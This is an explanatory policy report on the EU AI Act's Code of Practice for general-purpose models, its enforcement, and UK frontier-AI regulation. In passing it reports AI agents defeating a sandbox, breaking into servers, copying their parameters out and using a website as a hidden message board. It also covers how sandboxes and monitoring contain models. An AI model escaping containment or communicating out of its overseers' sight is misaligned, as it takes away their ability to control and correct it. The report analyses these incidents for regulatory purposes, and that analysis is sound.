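For each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it is. Its testers must match the skills of the attackers in its scenarios and use the tools that customers will have. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because otherwise they might measure how often the model refuses a request rather than whether it could carry it out. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

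Under Measure 3.4, the company may express its estimate in numbers or words. It could estimate a 2% to 5% chance per year that criminals use the model to cause €1 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of €20 million to €50 million a year. It could instead rate the risk "moderate". The AI Office can challenge numbers more easily, but they may give a false impression of how much is known about a new danger such as loss of control.

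### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 requires the company to divide each of the four risks into *tiers*, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Leeds company might define its first tier as the ability to break into poorly defended networks, which its model already has, and its second as the ability to find unknown flaws in well-defended software. If the second tier started at 10 successes in 50 hard test attacks, the company could treat seven successes as reaching it. The company must leave some safety margin of this kind because testers may have missed part of the model's ability.

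Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add protections and repeat the assessment, and they may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Critics object that companies set their own acceptable level of risk. The Leeds company chose 10 successes, but a rival could choose 20 and release a more dangerous model while still following the Code. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose the higher number.

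Defenders of the Code can reply that each company must justify its limits in writing to the AI Office, which can challenge them, and that regulators in older industries set numerical limits using long accident records, which do not exist for advanced AI. This lack of records is a good reason to let companies propose the first limits, but a weaker reason to let the limits differ permanently when the danger is the same. The AI Office receives every signatory's framework, so it is well placed to compare them and press companies with lax limits to tighten them.

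### Safety and security measures

The company must choose safeguards that are strong enough for the way it releases the model and that withstand attempts to get around them. Examples in Measure 5.1 include removing dangerous material from training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse certain requests, and at first giving access only to vetted users. For the Leeds model, the company might let anyone use it for ordinary programming but verify the identity of customers who want to test network security.

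Security measures protect the model, mainly against theft. A thief who copies the parameters can run the model without the company's filters. The Code's minimum standard is protection against a group about as capable as ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must also protect itself against insiders, which the Code defines to include AI models. To stop a model from copying itself out, Appendix 4.4 calls for *sandboxes*, sealed environments that limit what the model can reach. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier of this kind in July 2026, so the company also needs to test its sandbox.

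Signatories must also plan for other attackers they expect. The Code's definition of its minimum attacker covers only non-state groups, and a foreign intelligence service could easily spend more than €1 million. A company that thinks a foreign government might want its model therefore needs to go beyond the minimum.

### The model report

By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what circumstances would make them unacceptable. It includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can examine what the model did as well as its scores. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

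If the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days after the due date. It would first provide an interim report with its main justification. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the model could already have thousands of users by the time an official finds a mistake in the report.

The company must update the report if its justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, the company must also provide a new version of the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

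### External evaluation

The company cannot normally rely only on its own tests, because Appendix 3.5 requires *independent external evaluators* to test the model before release. The evaluators must not depend financially on the company and must have expertise in the risk they test for. If the Leeds company advertises for evaluators for 20 business days and gives them another 20 to test the model, the process takes eight weeks, so it would have to start by early May to be ready for 1 July.

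The Code makes two exceptions. One lets a signatory skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and the company must have no reason to expect materially greater risk. This exception applies to each risk separately. The Leeds company might be able to use it for biological weapons by comparing the new model with its previous one, but not for cyber offence if the new model is better at hacking.

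This exception avoids repeated tests on near-identical models. Its weakness is that any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without outside testing, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore use one model that was never externally evaluated to justify skipping external evaluation of another.

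The other exception applies if a company searches early but cannot find qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself in the Model Report. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, so without this exception a company might have to delay a release for reasons outside its control. But a company may also find no evaluators because it offers poor terms. The AI Office could prevent this by keeping a public list of qualified evaluators, and the Code already invites small firms to ask the Office for help.

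### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the company monitors how people use the model and what goes wrong. It can collect complaints, pay people who find flaws and watch online forums for signs of misuse. It must also give suitable outside researchers free access to the most capable version, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against researchers who follow its rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

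Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the first report of a serious incident. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out | 5 days |
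| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Suppose the Leeds company learns on 4 October 2027 that a customer used its model to break into a hospital's network. It must report by 9 October, or by 6 October if the attack caused serious and irreversible disruption to the hospital. The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

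These deadlines are strict, but they start only when a company learns what has happened. For Anthropic's break-in of April 2026, a five-day limit would have started only in July, when the company found out. The Code therefore also requires signatories to track relevant information before anything goes wrong, since records may be lost by the time a company starts looking.

### How one vague commitment gained content

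Commitment 8 requires signatories to "clearly define responsibilities" for systemic risk at every level of the company. This requirement alone gives a company little guidance. For example, a safety manager who reports to the head of product has a clear responsibility, but might struggle to stop that person from releasing a product.

The Code describes one arrangement that normally satisfies the measure. A board committee oversees risk, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who may not run research or products, monitors them. An internal audit team or similar body checks on the board's behalf whether the system works. In a firm as small as the Leeds company, one board member can replace the committee.

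Companies can organise themselves differently, but they then have to guess what else would be good enough. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addressed this question. It interprets the commitment by its ordinary meaning, its purpose and related EU law, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it draws up a list of priorities and a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities. The report does not change the Code's wording, but companies can use it to decide who should do what, and the AI Office could use the same checklist when it asks them to explain their choices.

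Outside researchers already check for some of the same things. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee for risk. Staff training and safety drills also count towards a good "risk culture", another concept in Commitment 8 that is hard to measure. Researchers can use a checklist to confirm that a company has a risk officer, but they need evidence from real decisions to know whether anyone listens to that officer.

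### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the others are smaller developers, and the Safety and Security chapter may not apply to them. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

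Under Article 55, a company that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for any model with systemic risk, and the European Commission assesses whether they are good enough. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. A signatory can therefore point to a measure the Commission has already accepted, while Meta, which has not signed, has to persuade it that its own method works.

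Until August 2026, the European Commission was also lenient with signatories, treating those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. This makes it harder to extend the Code to companies that refuse to sign it.

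### Open-weight models

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download. If its licence is also free and open-source and the developer publishes enough information about the model, Article 53 waives the duties to keep documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model. The duties on copyright and the training summary still apply. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for these exemptions, so their developers have the same legal duties whether the model is open-weight or closed.

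These duties are harder to meet with an open-weight model. A company that sells access through its own servers can quickly add a filter or shut the model down. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall their copies, and they can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. The Code requires signatories to take their release strategy into account, so a safeguard that is adequate on a company's servers may not be adequate for a model people can download. Developers can restrict dangerous uses in the licence, though this is unlikely to deter criminals. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the Commission's guidelines accept reasonable safety terms of this kind.

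The Code relaxes its security measures when theft of the model would make little difference. The measures end once the developer publishes the model's parameters, and they do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. The Leeds company might qualify for the second exemption because its model is mediocre at most tasks, but not if the model is better at hacking than every open-weight alternative.

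### Models released before August 2025

Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rule in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. This deadline applies to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out before the cut-off. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter gave all three as examples of models with systemic risk.

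According to Orrick, companies need not retrain an old model or make it "unlearn" material where that is not feasible, but they must disclose and justify any missing information. It is reasonable to accept an explanation in place of training records that nobody kept in 2023. It would be harder to accept one in place of a risk assessment, since a company can still test an old model for as long as it offers it. Developers replace their models so often that many may avoid the issue by withdrawing the old ones before the deadline.

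### Can small firms afford it?

Businesses have long complained about the cost of EU digital rules. When the Code came out in July 2025, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reported that companies found those rules too burdensome and wanted a delay. The Commission promised companies that signed the Code a "reduced administrative burden", but only compared with proving compliance another way.

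Large developers were already doing some of this work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the safety measures with leading companies' voluntary commitments and practices. The overlap suggests that the Code will add less to those companies' costs than its length implies, but it is little guide to the costs for a firm with 90 employees and no risk department.

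Compliance looks less expensive when compared with training. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training the Leeds model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 25 million chip-hours and costs about $50 million. Ten safety specialists at $200,000 a year each would add $2 million a year, or 4% of the training cost. The Code also lets small firms put less detail in their Model Reports.

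But if cheaper computing cut the cost of the same training run to $12.5 million in a few years, those ten specialists would add 16% to that cost. Cheaper computing would also bring more small firms over the threshold, but the experts who led the drafting had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They urged the Commission to give providers a fast, reliable way to contest their classification. That would help a small firm with an unremarkable model more than shorter reports would, while leaving the duties intact for a small firm whose model is dangerous.

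## How is the EU law enforced, and what has the Commission done so far?

*Article 88* of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's duties on model developers and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities, which enforce many of the Act's other rules, can ask the Commission to step in. The Commission's powers range from asking questions to taking a model off the EU market and fining its provider. By early December 2026 it had publicly used only the power to ask questions.

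### How a case begins

The AI Office can look into a provider on its own initiative, and others can bring it evidence. Companies that build products on a model can complain if they believe its provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). People who work with a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool, which the European Commission announced at the end of July. Whistleblowers are probably the better source on dangers inside a laboratory, since customers never see those dangers.

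The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the scientific panel to send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning with reasons, if the panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members, according to the panel's rules as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That means 31 of the 60 experts. Most of them work at universities, so finding 31 votes could take time in an emergency. After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers but does not have to. Article 90 gives the provider no right to reply at this stage.

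The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission's page about the panel. The meeting covered loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help develop more capable successors. The panel does not appear to have issued an alert afterwards.

### Asking for information

The Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and for any other information needed to assess compliance. For example, it could ask the 90-person company in Leeds for the test results behind its risk tiers. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the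 provider before the request is sent.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets procedural rules for evaluations and fines, allows a provider to ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

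### Testing the model

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Office must consult the AI Board first, and its request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

The procedural rules let officials ask for the model's source code and parameters, and for the same access as the provider's own employees. They can also make the provider switch off any logging of what they do. Otherwise, the provider could see which tests officials ran and prepare the model for later tests.

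When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence but shrinks an already small pool of candidates, because AI providers hire from it too. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

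### Changing or withdrawing a model

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can then require a provider to comply with its duties on documentation and copyright, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can require a recall without meeting that condition, as long as the recall is "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would still want test results first, because a court would probably ask why a milder measure was not enough.

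A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter. This suits both sides when they agree on the problem, and it gets safeguards in place sooner than a long dispute would.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that providers have the same procedural rights as companies under an EU law on product safety checks. Under that law's *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the company can challenge it. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before acting, unless the matter is too urgent.

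The procedural rules also let the Commission order *interim measures* in urgent cases, which can include keeping a model off the market. It can do this before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act. Since providers do not need approval to release a model, this is the Commission's quickest way to stop a release it considers dangerous.

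### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access to a model or ignored a required measure. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

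| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover. If the Leeds company had a turnover of €30 million, its maximum fine would be €15 million, half its turnover. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so it should rarely fine a small firm that much.

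For a large company, 3% of turnover is about 11 days of revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model a month before its rivals might decide to risk the fine. Losing access to the EU market could cost it far more, so an order to withdraw the model is the stronger threat. The maximum fine is also based on the previous year's turnover, so a company whose turnover rose from €5 billion last year to €20 billion this year would face at most €150 million. By comparison, companies that use AI in ways the Act bans face fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

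Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see much more of the file. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

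The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts that period, though the total normally cannot exceed ten years. So the Commission can send questions early without having to decide quickly whether to penalise anyone.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August, most likely on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this cannot be right for all of the requests, because on 26 August Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia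 had already received them.

One set of questions in the requests covered safety and security, including independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and the summaries of training data.

Accounts differ on who received which questions. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary or held informal talks with the AI Office, while the safety questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Borak's figure of 30 covers requests on both subjects. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which suggests some overlap between the groups. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

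The legal force of the requests is also disputed, because Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, as distinct from models, though they can be fined for a misleading answer. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish "simple" requests from other requests. The provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. If the Commission sent the August requests under Article 91, companies had to answer them, whatever the title.

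Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In November she said the largest companies had received questions about external testing and monitoring, and that the AI Office was analysing their replies.

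### From warnings to a possible investigation

On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian website as a message board, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

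Regnier gave a stronger warning on 11 September, telling reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier announced no order against any model, so the warning had no legal effect.

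In October several news outlets reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* used the word "investigation" in its headline but described a request for information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the AI Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report, dates the questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen's date is more reliable because it comes from the official in charge, although there may also have been an earlier exchange.

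The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal investigations to begin in December or January. The Commission's spokesman confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

### Does the Act cover a break-in during testing?

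The Commission may first have to show that the Act applies to these incidents, because the Act exempts research models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading is difficult to defend, because a model that breaks into a server may do harm in Europe without anyone having offered it for sale there.

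Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the break-ins show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 covers risks from development, so this argument is fairly strong for a model that the company sells or plans to sell, but weaker for OpenAI's unreleased research model.

A company could also argue that a fine would be retroactive, because the best-known break-ins took place before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that the same failure continued after that date, for example because the company had not corrected its risk assessment.

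### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI Omnibus, is a regulation that amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the Commission's new powers began. It is best known for delaying the rules on *high-risk AI systems*, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses borrowers. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus will also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

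None of this postponed the duties on general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, confirms that the Omnibus did not affect the enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August. The official text of Articles 93 and 101 as of 27 July also shows no amendment to the recall powers or the maximum fine.

The Omnibus strengthened enforcement against AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. The AI Office supervises a system when the same company makes both the system and the model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. According to Mondaq, Article 75a lets officials inspect the provider's premises and interview people there. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar power for models. Officials could therefore visit a company's offices to investigate its chatbot, but to investigate the model itself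 they would have to rely on documents, answers to their questions, and remote or on-site access to the model.

### Can the AI Office do the job?

According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If 55 to 85 models exceed the compute threshold by the end of the year, as estimated earlier, there will be roughly two models for each member of the safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

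Even if all 38 people joined them, the two teams would have only 110 staff. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Checking every provider closely is therefore unrealistic for now, but pursuing two or three cases against the leading developers looks feasible, particularly since the companies have to gather most of the evidence.

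The Commission has more expertise to draw on than one would expect from its staff numbers. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio and specialists in testing models, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, it will depend heavily on outside experts and the companies' own tests.

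The Commission's willingness to use its powers is harder to judge. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups published an open letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would lose credibility unless it was prepared to impose penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

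The Commission defends a more gradual approach. An official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the office's guidance describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step. One good reason for this approach is that engineers may correct a fault within days if officials explain it to them, whereas a case for a fine could take years. Losing an early case over models in testing would also weaken the Commission's position in later ones. Any action against American companies also risks a dispute with the US government, though the Commission still fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July.

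The record since August supports the letter on one important point. In November Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. By her account, the detailed questions about the incidents went out 15 weeks after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Office could have sent those questions in August while continuing its dialogue with both companies. Formal questions would not have committed it to a case, and they would have made the companies liable to fines for incomplete answers from the start.

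## Why does the UK have no law on frontier models yet?

British ministers have accepted since February 2024 that the most powerful AI models will eventually need binding rules. Three prime ministers have held office since then, and none has introduced a bill. Rishi Sunak's government wanted more certainty before legislating. Keir Starmer's government promised a law and then postponed it more than once. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, wants countries to agree on common principles first and has set no date for a British law.

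### How ministers came to favour binding rules

The five principles in the March 2023 white paper covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. Ministers also proposed a central team to assess risks and coordinate the regulators, and consulted on the plan for 12 weeks, according to the AI Standards Hub's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The principles had no legal force, and the government said only that it would consider a duty of "due regard", which would oblige regulators to take them into account.

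The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a group of MPs, wanted that duty in law and called in August 2023 for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill". The King's Speech that November, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for new laws, contained no such bill. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, warned in *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* that this had been the last chance to pass significant legislation before the general election, and probably before 2025. The bill he wanted would have strengthened the regulators of hiring, medicine and finance without placing duties on the developers of models.

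Ministers took up the question of developers in their response to the consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 6 February 2024. They kept the white paper's approach for most AI but treated the most capable general-purpose systems as a special case. They said these systems had "the least coverage by existing regulation while presenting some of the greatest potential risk" (quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft). They explained that existing rules deal better with risks that appear when people use a model than with risks that arise while a company develops it.

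The response also doubted that voluntary measures by companies would be enough, saying they would probably be "incommensurate to the risk", according to the trade publication Computer Weekly. A government press release from the same day, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, accordingly presented a case for "future targeted, binding requirements". A summary by another law firm, Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, suggests that these would have applied only to the very few organisations able to build the most powerful AI systems.

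The government did not commit to a date. It would legislate only when "confident that it's the right thing to do", according to Mayer Brown's *UK Government Response to AI Regulation Consultation* (2024). It expected to publish an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, but lost the general election in July.

### Labour's promise and the delays

Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation for a "handful of companies" was therefore close to what the Conservatives had already outlined. The main difference was that Labour committed itself to acting. Its first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, weakened that commitment. The government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but its list of bills for the session included none on AI.

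In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate during the following year. He planned to make the companies' existing commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into a body independent of ministers. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the government had delayed the bill until the summer, and in June that it had delayed the bill by at least another year. By then Kyle wanted a more "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright.

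The King's Speech of May 2026, which opened a new session of Parliament, did not announce a bill on frontier models either. In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described peers' frustration that the comprehensive legislation promised under Starmer had not appeared, and reported no progress under Burnham.

The government's Regulating for Growth Bill does not regulate frontier models, although some websites claim it does. Burnham's response to MPs in November 2026 is good evidence of this. When they asked whether he would introduce a dedicated AI bill, he did not say that one was already before Parliament. Ministers instead connect AI risks with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals mainly with the security of essential services.

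### What Britain has in place of a law

A company that uses AI in Britain still has to obey data protection, equality and consumer law, as well as the rules of its own industry. Some regulators also have powers over developers. The Information Commissioner's Office can demand information from a company that trained a model on personal data, and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for serious breaches. But it can only enforce data protection law. If a model broke out of a test and attacked a server, the Commissioner could ask whether anyone's personal data had leaked, but could not require the developer to contain the model better.

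The government still defends this system. On 20 November 2026, it emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators in its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had called for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The response of February 2024 provides a strong counterargument, since ministers concluded then that the same regulators left a gap where the risk was greatest, and Parliament has not closed that gap since.

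Voluntary commitments already cover part of what a law might require. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. These promises resemble the EU's Code of Practice, but no statute backs them, so a company can abandon them without breaking British law.

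### What AISI can and cannot compel

AISI has considerable expertise. It employs more than a hundred technical specialists, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). Its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). That suggests very roughly $80 million a year.

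Without statutory powers, however, AISI cannot compel a developer to do anything, and it sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The EU's supervisors have the powers that AISI lacks:

| Action | AISI | European Commission, through the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model already on sale | Yes, with the access any customer can buy | Yes, and it can require deeper access |
| Obtain a model's source code or parameters | Only if the developer agrees | Can require access for an evaluation |
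| Obtain documents and answers to questions | Only if the developer agrees | Can require them and fine a company that refuses |
| Receive reports of serious incidents | Only if the developer chooses to report | Providers of models with systemic risk must report |
| Stop or reverse a release | No | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fine a developer | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

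Suppose AISI tests a model with the developer's agreement two weeks before its release and finds that it can plan an attack on a water company. AISI can tell the developer, warn ministers and advise the water company, but neither AISI nor ministers can order the developer to delay the release.

Under voluntary testing, engineers may speak more openly to scientists who cannot punish them, and both sides can change the tests from one model to the next without waiting for new regulations. Companies also get free expert help in finding faults. These benefits help explain why developers have cooperated with AISI since 2023.

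The weakness is that a company can stop cooperating when the results matter most. Anthropic, for example, decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business and technology committee, gave the Prime Minister another example, according to the transcript he published, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He said that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or security measures, but under the current arrangements no British official can demand the unredacted version to judge those reasons.

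### Five explanations for the delay

The most common explanations are alignment with the United States, the pursuit of economic growth, the dispute over copyright, a lack of parliamentary time and uncertainty about what to regulate. The evidence for each is stronger for some years than for others.

The explanation that Britain wanted to stay aligned with the United States fits the events of early 2025 best. In February 2025, the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with Donald Trump's new administration. The same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The British government gave other reasons for refusing, including the declaration's lack of practical detail on global governance. The timing makes American influence plausible, but the direct evidence comes from anonymous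 sources.

American influence is a weaker explanation for the lack of a law in late 2026. The Associated Press contrasts Prime Minister Burnham's call for international guardrails with Trump's dismissal of the need for them. If Burnham mainly wanted to avoid annoying Washington, he probably would not have made AI safety the priority of his G20 presidency. He might still prefer an international negotiation that includes the United States to a British law that would mostly affect American companies.

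Hopes for economic growth have influenced policy throughout the period. Both the white paper and the 2024 response had "pro-innovation" in their titles, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called advances in AI a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" in her foreword to the response. These hopes explain why ministers did not want a broad law like the AI Act, but they are a less convincing reason for having no law at all, because Labour's proposal would have exempted almost every British business. The few companies it would have covered are also potential investors in Britain, and ministers may have feared losing that investment. But some of those companies now want governments to act. According to the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham said that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed.

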